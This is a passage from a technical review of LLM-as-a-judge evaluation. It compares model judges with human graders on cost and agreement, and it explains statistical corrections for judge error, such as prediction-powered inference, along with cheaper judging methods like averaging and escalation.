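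| | Essays | Biology answers |
|---|---|---|
| One non-expert's time | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| One non-expert's cost | $300 | $240 |
| GPT-4.1's time | 10 seconds | 16 seconds |
| GPT-4.1's cost | $0.19 | $0.16 |
| Error, simple comparison (non-experts / GPT-4.1) | 13.2% / 9.5% | 18.7% / 13.4% |
| Error, strictest test (non-experts / GPT-4.1) | 15.6% / 12.6% | 13.7% / 12.2% |

GPT-4.1 graded the essays significantly more accurately than the non-expert research assistants in both analyses. On the biology answers, it was significantly more accurate in the simple comparison but not in the strictest test, which adjusts for differences between individual graders. That adjustment lowers the research assistants' estimated error from 18.7% to 13.7%, apparently because it uses one of the three as the baseline instead of their average. If so, GPT-4.1 was clearly more accurate than the average research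 assistant and about as accurate as a better one.

Dev and colleagues calculated that, with their small samples, they could reliably detect only differences of at least about 3.5 percentage points on the essays and 8 points on the biology answers. The lack of a significant difference in biology therefore doesn't show that GPT-4.1 and the research assistants were equally accurate. According to the appendix, the graders were neither encouraged to use AI tools nor discouraged from using them, so some may have graded with a chatbot's help.

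The cost ratio of about 1,500 to 1 depends on RAND's wage of $60 an hour. The appendix repeats the calculation for crowd workers paid $12 an hour plus a platform fee of a third. One grader would then cost $79.90 for the essays, about 420 times as much as GPT-4.1, and $63.98 for the biology answers, about 400 times as much. The appendix gives the essay ratio as 726, but $79.90 divided by $0.19 is 420. Even if crowd workers graded four times as fast as RAND's staff, they would cost about 100 times as much as GPT-4.1.

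None of these sums includes the cost of the expert grades, which were needed to show that GPT-4.1 was more accurate than the administrative assistants. An evaluator with a new task has to pay for such grades first. The models are also old, so the figures probably understate the accuracy of current judges. However, the biology answers were written by Mistral-7B, a small 2023 model, and a current model's mistakes may be harder to find.

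RAND's summary recommends that evaluators use language-model judges to replace or supplement non-experts in large evaluations. The evidence supports this for work like the study's essays, although three people per task is very few. It doesn't support replacing experts, because the study counted the experts' grades as correct and never tested how well one expert could predict the others' grades.

### Business plans, research ideas and empathy

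*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of business decisions, can be used to compare an LLM judge with human experts. For the benchmark, 47 professionals wrote 413 questions based on cases they had worked on, and gave each question a checklist of 5 to 10 things that a good answer should do. Six current models answered every question, and their responses averaged about 7,500 words. Two experts independently graded each response with the checklist and a rubric of five qualities, and ranked the six responses to each question. This took more than 4,000 hours. One LLM judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, then did the same grading.

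Agreement was measured with *Kendall's tau*, the share of pairs of items that two graders put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.34 means the graders agree on the order of 67% of pairs, and a tau of 0.47 means they agree on 74%.

| Basis of the ranking | Two experts | Judge and one expert |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 0.34 | 0.47 |
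| Rubric | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Checklist | 0.43 | 0.51 |

The judge agreed with an individual expert more closely than a second expert did. As in InFoBench, people agreed with each other more when they answered specific questions than when they gave general impressions.

Arnal and colleagues still conclude that human evaluation is unmatched, because the judge exaggerated the differences between models. On the five-point rubric, the judge gave the best model, Claude Fable 5, an average of 4.54, compared with 4.14 from the experts. It gave the weakest, Mistral Large, 2.72, compared with 3.04 from the experts. Arnal and colleagues believe this exaggeration produced the higher correlation, but stretching the scores can't raise the correlation by itself, because Kendall's tau depends only on the order of the responses. The popular-verdict effect is a more likely explanation. The judge's scores may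 have stayed close to the models' general quality, while each expert's scores also reflected personal views about particular responses.

The judge was more useful for ranking the models than for measuring how much of the checklist a model covered. It put the six models in the same order as the experts did, for a tiny fraction of 4,000 hours' pay. But it found that Mistral Large covered 27% of the checklist, while the experts' figure was 38%. Only one judge was tested, and another model's scores might be closer to the experts'.

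Research proposals are a harder case. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers graded them from 1 to 5, with four grading each proposal. At first, two researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their grades. Agreement reached 68% among revised grades given with strong confidence.

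The final test consists of 92 pairs for which a confident researcher's grades differed by at least two points. Other researchers' grades matched these labels 77% of the time. A more common measure gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs. The best model, Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and the worst matched about 41%. Each model's margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so almost all of them were indistinguishable from guessing.

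Some of the gap comes from the models misapplying the rubric, which told all graders not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. The models' explanations show that they often relied on the question anyway. Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it matched only about a quarter on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues report in the full paper that removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

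A reader of the *TASTE* announcement objected that neither the researchers, who had only about ten minutes per proposal, nor the models, which could not search the web, could form a considered opinion. The schedule in the paper confirms the ten minutes, so the test measures quick impressions, and the labels might change if the researchers had a day for each proposal. Strong general ability doesn't guarantee a good score. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored near chance on TASTE, although they were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

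Agreement can vary just as much within one task. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) cites results on empathic communication from a different group led by a Kumar, not the one that tested judges with and without source documents. Across 21 aspects of empathy, weighted kappa between experts and language models ranged from 0.17, not far above chance, to 0.86, which is very good. The shop therefore needs separate agreement figures for tone, faithfulness and suitability, because a judge that is excellent on one may be nearly useless on another, and an average would hide the difference.

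### Which people does the judge agree with?

Agreement also depends on who the people are. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, had Qwen2.5 models of six sizes rate SummEval's 1,600 news summaries, which 16 systems wrote from 100 articles. Three experts and five crowd workers had already rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The largest model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowd workers', where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

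This judge would have looked promising in a study that used only the experts and worthless in one that used only the crowd workers. A better judge wouldn't have agreed more with the crowd workers. From the smallest model to the largest, which was 64 times the size, the correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but the correlation with the crowd workers never exceeded about 0.05. The experts' ratings predicted the crowd workers' ratings no better than the judge's did.

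The crowd workers agreed with one another quite well, which suggests they weren't clicking at random. One worker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four. Their ratings depended partly on which article a summary came from. Which system wrote the summary explained only about 1% of the variation in their ratings, compared with 18% to 34% for the experts. Perhaps the workers were rating how clear or interesting the news story was, but Narayanan could not identify the cause. The experts also followed a different procedure, since they saw one another's first-round scores before giving their final ones.

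Both groups would have passed the usual check, which is whether graders agree with each other. That check measures *reliability* (whether graders would give similar ratings again) but not *validity* (whether they are rating what the evaluator wants to know about). Narayanan suggests also checking how much of the variation in human ratings depends on which system wrote the text. If almost none does, the ratings can't be used to compare systems, however consistent they are.

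The judge was still much worse than a person with the right expertise. One expert's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with the average of the other two, compared with 0.55 for the judge. Part of that gap comes from the experts having seen one another's scores. Qwen2.5 is also an old model family, so the gap may be smaller today.

### When more than one verdict is defensible

Experts with the same training can disagree about a question because it has no single right answer. For example, the Cedar, a folding bike, might suit a customer who rides four flat miles to work, or it might be unsuitable because its wheels are small and mudguards aren't mentioned. A careful grader could defend either verdict, but the grading form allows only a yes or a no.

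*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three reasons why human ratings differ: graders may understand the question differently, have a lapse of attention, or find several ratings reasonable but have to pick one because the form requires it. A majority vote reduces their ratings to a single gold label, which hides why they disagreed. Adding more graders averages out the lapses of attention but does not address the other two causes.

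Forcing a single verdict on ambiguous replies can make the worse judge look better. Suppose the shop tests two judges on 100 replies. The right verdict on suitability is clear for 70 of them and debatable for the other 30, which recommend the Cedar. The human graders give shops the benefit of the doubt, so the gold label for all 30 is "met". Judge X makes ten mistakes on the clear cases but is just as lenient about the Cedar, so it agrees with 90 of the 100 labels. Judge Y gets every clear case right but is strict about the Cedar, so it agrees with only 70. The shop would choose X, although a careful person could defend every verdict Y gave.

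Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models rate whether online comments were toxic. The usual validation methods selected a judge that performed up to 34% worse than the one they selected when a comment could have more than one correct rating. This figure comes from a single set of comments. The loss should be smaller for most other criteria, because toxicity is especially contentious.

They recommend having graders mark every rating they consider reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option for cases where yes and no are both reasonable. This "maybe" differs from MCJudgeBench's "partial", which means a response met part of the constraint. The shop could then count a judge's verdict as wrong only if the graders had ruled it out. Each human label takes a little longer to collect this way, but the labels show which constraints are too vague to test a judge on.

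The shop could instead change the constraint from "suits this customer" to "has mudguards and a luggage rack according to the leaflet". People and model judges would then agree almost every time, but they would also reject every reply that recommends the Cedar, including those sent to customers who would have been happy with it.

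## Can a large number of cheap verdicts make up for their errors?

A verdict costs about one cent from the bicycle shop's judge and about 40 cents from a person, so 500 human verdicts cost as much as 20,000 from the judge. Collecting more verdicts removes some kinds of error but not others.

### Random and systematic error

Any score from a sample has *random error*. With different customers' messages, or another run of the same judge, the score would come out a little higher or lower. These differences average out as verdicts accumulate. If a judge passes a share $p$ of $N$ independent cases, the 95% margin of error is

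$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}},$$

so four times as many verdicts halve it. *Systematic error* is whatever would remain after an infinite number of verdicts.

Suppose the judge checks whether replies are faithful to the leaflet. It passes 95% of the faithful replies and 40% of the unfaithful ones, and the model under test is faithful in 70% of its replies. The judge then passes

0.95 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 78.5%

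of all replies. The margin of error is 8 points with 100 replies and 0.8 points with 10,000, but the score stays around 78.5%. The larger sample only makes the shop more confident of a figure that is 8.5 points too high.

A better model that is faithful in 80% of its replies scores 84%, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 5.5. In general, let $\theta$ be the true share of replies that meet the constraint, $t$ the share of those that the judge passes, and $f$ the share of the others that it wrongly passes. The observed share is

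$$p = t\theta + f(1-\theta) = f + (t-f)\,\theta.$$

The measured difference between two models is their true difference multiplied by $t-f$, here 0.55. This judge overrates models whose true score is below 89% and underrates those above it. At 89%, its false passes and false fails cancel.

The ranking stays the same as long as $t$ and $f$ are the same for every model. To tell the 70% model from the 80% model, the shop needs about 2.7 times as many verdicts from this judge as from a perfect one, which is easily affordable at a fortieth of the human price. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, simulated an even worse judge on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. They replaced the answer key with the judge's own answers, which were right 60% of the time and otherwise randomly chosen wrong answers. The ranking of the models barely changed.

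Llama 3 70B answers 79% of MMLU questions correctly, yet it ranked ten leading models badly. Models tend to make the same mistakes, and a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it shares the error. This can even reverse a ranking. For example, suppose that a judge answers 80% of a yes-or-no test correctly, model A gets those questions and half of the rest right, for a total of 90%, and model B gets everything right. Graded against the judge's answers, A scores 90%, because it also matches the judge on the 10% that both get wrong, while B scores only 80%.

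### Correcting for the judge's error rates

Anyone who knows $t$ and $f$ can solve the equation above for the true share:

$$\theta = \frac{p-f}{t-f}.$$

For the shop's judge this gives (78.5 − 40) / (95 − 40), which is 70%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges and estimates the two rates from a sample that both people and the judge have labelled. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two answers, this *error-rate correction* brought the average bias close to zero for all six models tested, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

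The formula becomes unstable when $t$ and $f$ are close, because it divides by their difference. Suppose a judge passes 60% of faithful replies and 50% of unfaithful ones. If 70% of a model's replies are faithful, the judge passes 57% of all its replies. If the labelled sample gives 53% for $f$, the corrected estimate is (57 − 53) / (60 − 53), or 57%. If the sample gives 47%, the estimate is 77%. An error of three points in $f$ is common with 150 unfaithful replies in the sample, and a somewhat larger one can push the estimate below zero.

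The correction also fails when error rates differ between models. Suppose the shop measures its judge on an older model's replies ($t$ = 95%, $f$ = 40%) and then tests a newer model whose mistakes are subtler, so the judge passes 60% of them. The older model is faithful in 70% of its replies and the newer one in 65%. The judge passes 78.5% of the older model's replies and 82.75% of the newer one's, so the uncorrected pass rates already rank the models in the wrong order. Correcting both with the older model's rates gives 70% and 78%, which makes the newer model appear 8 points better although it is 5 points worse.

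### Correcting the average instead

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without $t$ and $f$. The judge checks all $N$ replies, and people also label a random subset of $n$. With $\hat y$ for the judge's verdict and $y$ for the human one (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\,(y_j-\hat y_j).$$

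Suppose people find 350 of 500 replies faithful and the judge passes 392 of the same 500. The average difference between the human and judge verdicts is −42/500, or −8.4 points, so the shop lowers the judge's overall pass rate from 78.5% to 70.1%.

The variance of the estimate, which is the square of its typical random error, is approximately

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat y)}{N} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(y-\hat y)}{n}.$$

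Adding judge verdicts shrinks the first term. The second term depends on how often the judge and the people disagree and on how many replies the people label, so once $N$ is in the thousands, more judge verdicts make little difference.

If the judge is poor, the second term can exceed the variance of the human labels alone, and the judge does harm. A tuned version known as PPI++ prevents this by multiplying the judge's contribution by a weight $\lambda$:

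$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar y + \lambda\,(\bar{\hat y}_{\text{all}} - \bar{\hat y}_{\text{labelled}}).$$

Here $\bar y$ is the average human label, and the bracket is the judge's average on all replies minus its average on the labelled ones. A weight of 1 gives the plain method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight for the shop's judge is about 0.68.

The following table applies each method to the model whose true rate is 70%, with 500 human labels and a very large number of judge verdicts.

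| Method | Error | Human labels that would be as precise |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 8.5 points too high | – |
| Human labels alone | ±4.0 points | 500 |
| Error-rate correction | ±5.2 points | about 300 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.4 points | about 710 |
| Tuned version | ±3.2 points | about 800 |

With this judge, the error-rate correction is less precise than ignoring the judge. The tuned version adds the equivalent of 300 human labels, which is useful but far fewer than the 20,000 verdicts the same money seemed to buy.

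The two corrections rank the same way beyond this example. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that prediction-powered inference has lower variance than the error-rate correction for any judge that is better than chance but imperfect, if the labelled replies are a random sample of the replies under test. They also showed that no method does better than the tuned version of prediction-powered inference in large samples. In their simulations of a judge that was right 60% of the time on both kinds of case, the error-rate correction gave intervals about ten times as wide as the tuned version's.

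The error-rate correction works better when the labelled replies come from another source. Suppose the shop's 500 labels are for an old model that was faithful in only half of its replies. The judge passes 67.5% of that model's replies, 17.5 points too many. Subtracting 17.5 points from the new model's 78.5% gives 61%, although its true rate is 70%. The error-rate correction still gives 70% because it uses only $t$ and $f$, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues prefer it for this reason. However, it requires the judge to pass the new model's mistakes exactly as often as the old model's. This is a strong assumption, since judges sometimes favour mistakes by models from their own family and find subtle mistakes harder to catch than obvious ones.

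Either correction has to be made at the same level as the score. For the response-level score, the shop should compare the judge's verdicts with the people's on whether a whole reply meets all five constraints. Correcting each constraint's pass rate and multiplying the results would assume that failures are independent, which they rarely are.

### When two models fail differently

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested the corrections on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with an answer key, so the true scores are known. Judges graded answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

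| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Judge alone | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Error-rate correction, same rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Error-rate correction, separate rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

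In biology, Gemma was better than Qwen, but the judge scored it well below Qwen, and the shared correction more than doubled the error. The judge separated right from wrong answers much better for Qwen ($t-f$ = 0.38) than for Gemma (0.09). Estimating separate rates for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. The tuned method correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead. Its interval also missed the true value in three of four versions of the biology comparison. The versions probably shared some calibration questions, so a single unlucky draw may explain all three misses.

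Fiedler recommends publishing $t-f$ for each model, with its uncertainty, before anyone trusts a corrected comparison. A clear difference in $t-f$ between models is a good reason not to share error rates, but the lack of a clear difference is weaker evidence that sharing them is safe. In mathematics, the difference was not statistically significant, yet the shared correction still produced a confident winner in what was practically a tie.

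It is therefore safest to label some replies from every model, but this removes much of the saving. At $600 per model, labels for ten models would cost the shop $6,000, several times the total cost of the judge.

### The factor-of-two limit

A better formula for combining the judge's verdicts with human labels can't greatly reduce the number of labels needed, at least for the strongest models. Dorner and colleagues proved that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method (one whose estimates are right on average) can cut that number by more than half. In their setting, people label a random sample of responses, the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts on any number of responses, and the human labels count as the truth. "No more accurate" means that the judge agrees with the human labels at most as often as the model's responses are correct. The theorem also assumes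 that the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time.

The proof has two parts. For yes-or-no outcomes, the model's true score and the judge's two error rates describe the situation completely. From these three numbers, Dorner and colleagues computed the Cramér–Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate, and found that the tuned version of prediction-powered inference reaches it. With unlimited judge verdicts, the best possible multiplier on the human labels is therefore

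$$\tau = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. The second part finds the largest $\rho^2$ that a judge can have without being more accurate than the model. They checked every combination of error rates at which a maximum could occur, and $\rho^2$ never exceeded one half. That makes $\tau$ at most 2.

Suppose, for example, that ten of 1,000 replies promise a false warranty and the judge also makes ten mistakes. If the mistakes are all false passes, the judge passes everything and its verdicts are useless. In the best case, they are all false fails, so the judge rejects 20 replies, ten of which are faulty. The other 980 are certainly fine, and each rejected reply has a 50% chance of being faulty. The total variance falls by about half, from 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 9.9 to 20 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5, and so does the number of labels needed.

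If the shop knew that this judge never missed a fault, a person could reread just the 20 rejected replies. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to labels on randomly chosen replies.

High agreement doesn't guarantee any saving, because much of it can be chance. If 90% of replies meet a constraint and a judge passes 90% at random, its average is correct, but $\rho$ is zero and the verdicts save no labels. The shop can't rely on that average either, because it can't know the average is correct without labelling replies.

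In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the savings mostly fell well short of the limit. On MMLU, the multiplier stayed below 2 except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge and experts' choices as the ground truth, it came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the multiplier stayed below 2 even when the strongest model judged the weakest.

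Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped consistently. The multiplier slightly exceeded 2 when Llama 3.1 405B judged Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge. It stayed below 2 for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge. Splitting MMLU into its 57 subjects made little difference. With Claude judging the weaker GPT-4, the multiplier exceeded 2 in only six subjects.

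### Is checking a constraint easier than meeting it?

Those experiments mostly used tasks in which judging is about as hard as answering. For example, a judge that doesn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question can't grade a response to it. Checking constraints can be easier than meeting them, because a model that has to meet eight at once may forget one, while a judge can consider each separately. In Vasileva's test, models met only about 41% of constraints when a prompt contained eight, and even a mediocre judge should be right more often than that. Giving the judge a reference answer that the model never saw also makes judging easier than answering.

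Dorner and colleagues extended their theorem to such cases. If the judge makes $\varepsilon$ times as many mistakes as the model, with $\varepsilon \le 1$, the multiplier can be at most $2/\varepsilon$. A judge that makes a fifth as many mistakes as the model could in principle make each human label as useful as ten. The actual multiplier can be much lower. The shop's first judge makes about half as many mistakes as the 70% model, so its limit is 3.9, but its multiplier is only 1.6.

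How much a judge helps also depends on how good the model is. An excellent judge might pass 98% of the constraints that an answer meets and only 5% of those it doesn't.

| Constraints the model meets | Value of one human label with this judge |
|---|---|
| 80% | 6.5 labels |
| 95% | 3.0 labels |
| 98% | 1.8 labels |

The judge is equally good in all three rows, but its rejections become less reliable as failures become rarer. By the last row, it is no more accurate than the model. A judge that saves a lot of labelling now may therefore save little on later models that fail less often.

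MCJudgeBench suggests that the limit often applies to constraints too. A small model wrote the benchmark's responses, and only three of the eleven judges were right more often than that model met its constraints. Even the best judge's limit is about 2.1. The judges' accuracies are for three labels, and merging "partial" with "no" would raise them somewhat, but checking these constraints was still not much easier than meeting them. The margin may be far larger for simple constraints, which can be checked by estimating $\rho$ on a labelled sample.

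### Do corrected judges beat human labels alone?

A shop with money for a fixed number of human labels can use them to correct a judge, or it can ignore the judge and average the labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues worked out when the error-rate correction wins. With unlimited judge verdicts and a large random sample of labels, it needs

$$\theta(1-\theta) \;>\; \frac{(1-\theta)\,f(1-f) + \theta\,t(1-t)}{(t-f)^2}.$$

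The left side is the variance of a single human label, and the right side is the variance that remains per label after the correction. For a judge that is equally accurate on met and unmet constraints, the condition requires an accuracy of about 85% if the model being judged meets half of its constraints, 89% if it meets 80%, and 96% if it meets 95%.

None of the seven judges that Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition. Stronger judges come closer, according to their poster at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, and their paper lists Claude Opus 4.6 among those nearer the boundary. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark of chatbot answers, even GPT-4.1-mini met the condition.

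The Chatbot Arena result is weaker evidence against model judges than it seems. It applies only to the error-rate correction. The tuned version of prediction-powered inference does at least as well as human labels alone, provided there are enough labels to choose the weight. The Arena's human labels are also single votes by members of the public, often on closely matched answers, and no judge can predict those votes very well. It is much easier to judge whether a leaflet promises two years or five.

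Still, the better method helps little on this kind of data. Chen, Lu and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4 with three rivals on Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and human votes for a tenth of the contests. The error-rate correction gave intervals 76 to 96 points wide for a win rate that runs from 0 to 100. The tuned version gave intervals 27 to 30 points wide, no narrower than 40 to 50 human votes would give without a judge. Based on the judges' estimated error rates, adding their verdicts helped about as much as collecting 2% to 28% more human votes, though these figures are rough because the samples were so small.

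Judges help more with safety questions. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied a test that certifies a model only if there is strong evidence that its failure rate is below a chosen limit. They compared a version that uses human labels alone with one that adds judge verdicts and allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. On toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers, the added verdicts made it considerably easier to certify acceptable models when the judge was good, but not when it was poor. Safer models required a better judge for the verdicts to help. Prediction-powered inference usually did better still, as Chen and colleagues' proof would suggest.

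All of these methods lose precision because they estimate the judge's error rates, or its average error, from a few human labels. If the shop already knew that $t$ is 95% and $f$ is 40%, 30,000 judge verdicts would make up for their errors and measure the model's faithfulness to within 0.9 points, with no new human labels. But if the shop used 95% and $t$ were actually 92%, the estimate would settle at 66% instead of the true 70%, and buying more verdicts would not correct it.

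In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but confine the error rates to a range that the human labels make plausible. This accepts a small bias in exchange for less random error. It lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the tuned version of prediction-powered inference and similar methods. Grouping responses by the judge's confidence and estimating separate error rates for each group lowered it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when human labels were scarcest. A 9% reduction is equivalent to having about 10% more human labels, and a 30% reduction to having about 43% more.

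## Which ways of making judging cheaper keep its accuracy?

Asking about several constraints in one call can nearly halve the cost of judging, and neither RAND nor Rao and Callison-Burch found a consistent loss of accuracy. Evaluators can save more by giving some or all of the work to a cheaper model, replacing the model with code, or judging fewer responses. These methods can reduce accuracy, and some of the published savings look large only because they were measured against an old, expensive model.

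### Averaging and escalation

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) compares four methods on 1,753 cases from RewardBench 2, a test for judges. Each case has a request and four responses, one of which is the best. The judge scored each response separately from 1 to 10, without reasoning at length first, and was right only if the best response scored higher than each of the other three.

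- *Averaging* takes the mean of eight scores for each response.
- A *criterion* is one extra sentence in the prompt about what matters in this kind of task, such as valid reasoning in mathematics.
- A *calibration example* shows the judge another response together with its score.
- *Escalation* has a small model score each response eight times and brings in a large model where the scores vary.

The table gives results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, with cost relative to a single score per response from the full model.

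| Method | Model | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score | GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| One score, criterion | GPT-5.4 | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| Eight scores | GPT-5.4 | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| Eight scores, calibration example | GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 5.6 |
| Eight scores, criterion | GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| Eight scores | GPT-5.4 mini | 79.2% | 1.2 |
| Eight scores, criterion | GPT-5.4 mini | 81.5% | 1.2 |
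| Eight scores | GPT-5.4 nano | 71.4% | 0.4 |
| Escalation, extra large-model scores where needed | mini and full | 74.9% | 1.6 |
| Escalation, blend of both models' scores | mini and full | 80.2% | 6.1 |

The mini model with eight averaged scores and a criterion matched the accuracy of the full model's eight scores at about a quarter of the cost. Claude Haiku 4.5, another small model, reached the highest accuracy with the same method, 85.8% at 1.3 times the baseline cost. Lail and Markham get their headline gain of 13.5 points by comparing this result with a single score from the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6, so part of the gain may come from the change of model. Within GPT-5.4, averaging and a criterion raised accuracy by 11.9 points.

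Eight scores cost only five times as much as one because the provider charged for the prompt once and returned eight answers. Eight separate requests would cost eight times as much, unless caching reduced the price of the repeated input. Scoring each response three times raised GPT-5.4's accuracy to 78.4%, about two-thirds of the gain from eight scores, for roughly twice the baseline cost.

The scoring rule exaggerates the benefit of averaging because it counts a tie for first place as an error, and two responses often get the same whole-number score. GPT-5.4's top scores tied in 20.4% of cases with one score per response and in 4.5% with eight. If every tie were between the best response and one other, and a coin toss settled it, accuracy would be about 82% with one score and 84% with eight, a gain of two points instead of ten. The real gain is probably between two and ten points, because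 some ties don't include the best response.

Averaging is more useful for ranking responses than for checking constraints, because a yes-or-no verdict on a single constraint leaves no such ties to break. A model also tends to repeat its mistakes across votes, as the Qwen3 juries showed, so if one verdict usually misses the bicycle shop's five-year warranty, eight are unlikely to catch it.

The hardest part of RewardBench 2 was the one closest to constraint checking, with cases that test precise instructions such as formatting rules. GPT-5.4 got 34.0% of these cases right with one score and 48.8% with eight scores and a criterion, compared with 79% to 93% in the other categories. The gap is far too large to be chance, even with only 159 such cases. Code can check many constraints of this kind at almost no cost.

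Escalation did badly because the variation in the small model's scores was a poor sign of error. The scores varied more on a case the model got wrong than on one it got right only about 60% of the time. Escalation could also add little, since the mini model's average was already within 2.3 points of the full model's. The calibration example helped slightly with one score per response and not measurably with eight. Lail and Markham didn't test whether these results hold for judges that reason, whose scores may have less random variation to average out.

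Another option is to train a small model specifically to score responses. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that a model with eight billion parameters scored 86.5% on RewardBench 2, compared with 83.2% for a group of LLM judges. The group did better on two other benchmarks. These scores may not be comparable with those of Lail and Markham, who left out one category of the test. Such a model gives each response only a single overall score.

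### Escalation with a guarantee

Lail and Markham's escalation rule had no accuracy target. The method in *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) lets the evaluator set one, such as 85% agreement with people, and accepts only the verdicts that are likely to meet it. Its judges choose the better of two responses.

**Estimating confidence.** The judge sees five example comparisons with the choices that one human annotator made, and gives a probability that each new response is the better one. It does this five times, each time with examples from a different annotator. The confidence in a verdict is the highest average probability,

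$$c(x) = \max_y \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j(y \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the case, $y$ is a possible verdict and $p_j$ is the probability from the $j$-th of $N$ *simulated annotators*. If the five probabilities for the first response are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, the judge chooses that response with a confidence of 0.74.

To set the confidence threshold, people label about 500 cases, and the judge gives a verdict and a confidence for each. The procedure starts from a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and lowers it step by step. At each step, it uses the labelled cases above the threshold to calculate an upper limit on the judge's true rate of disagreement with people, and it stops when this limit exceeds the permitted rate. Suppose the shop permits 10% disagreement. At one threshold, 200 labelled cases qualify and the judge disagrees with people on 12 (6%). The upper limit, at 90% confidence,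 is just under 9%, so the threshold passes. At a looser threshold, 300 cases qualify and the judge disagrees on 25 (8.3%). The upper limit is now nearly 11%, so the shop keeps the stricter threshold.

A cheap model judges each new case first. If its confidence is below its threshold, the case goes to a stronger model with its own threshold. If the strongest model's confidence is also below its threshold, the case gets no verdict.

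With $\lambda$ for the threshold and $\alpha$ for the permitted rate of disagreement, the guarantee is

$$P(\text{judge agrees with people} \mid c(x) \ge \lambda) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

and it should hold for at least 90% of the labelled samples that the evaluator might happen to draw.

Jung and colleagues tested a sequence of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on votes from Chatbot Arena, with a target of 85% agreement with people. GPT-4 alone agreed about 78% of the time. The sequence met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. It gave a verdict on 63.2% of cases, and GPT-4 supplied 17.5% of those verdicts. When they chose GPT-4's threshold from the observed error rate, without the upper limit, GPT-4 met the target in 54% of splits.

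The savings depend on how many annotators the judge simulates. With five, the sequence cost 2.8 times as much per case as one ordinary GPT-4 verdict. With one, it cost 0.66 times as much and covered 60.9% of cases. At a target of 80%, with one simulated annotator, it cost about a fifth as much as GPT-4 and covered 77.6%. On AlpacaEval, most of the method's benefit seems to come from averaging over different prompts rather than from imitating individual people. The method cut the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its actual agreement with people from 0.217 to 0.095, while using examples with random labels cut it to 0.113.

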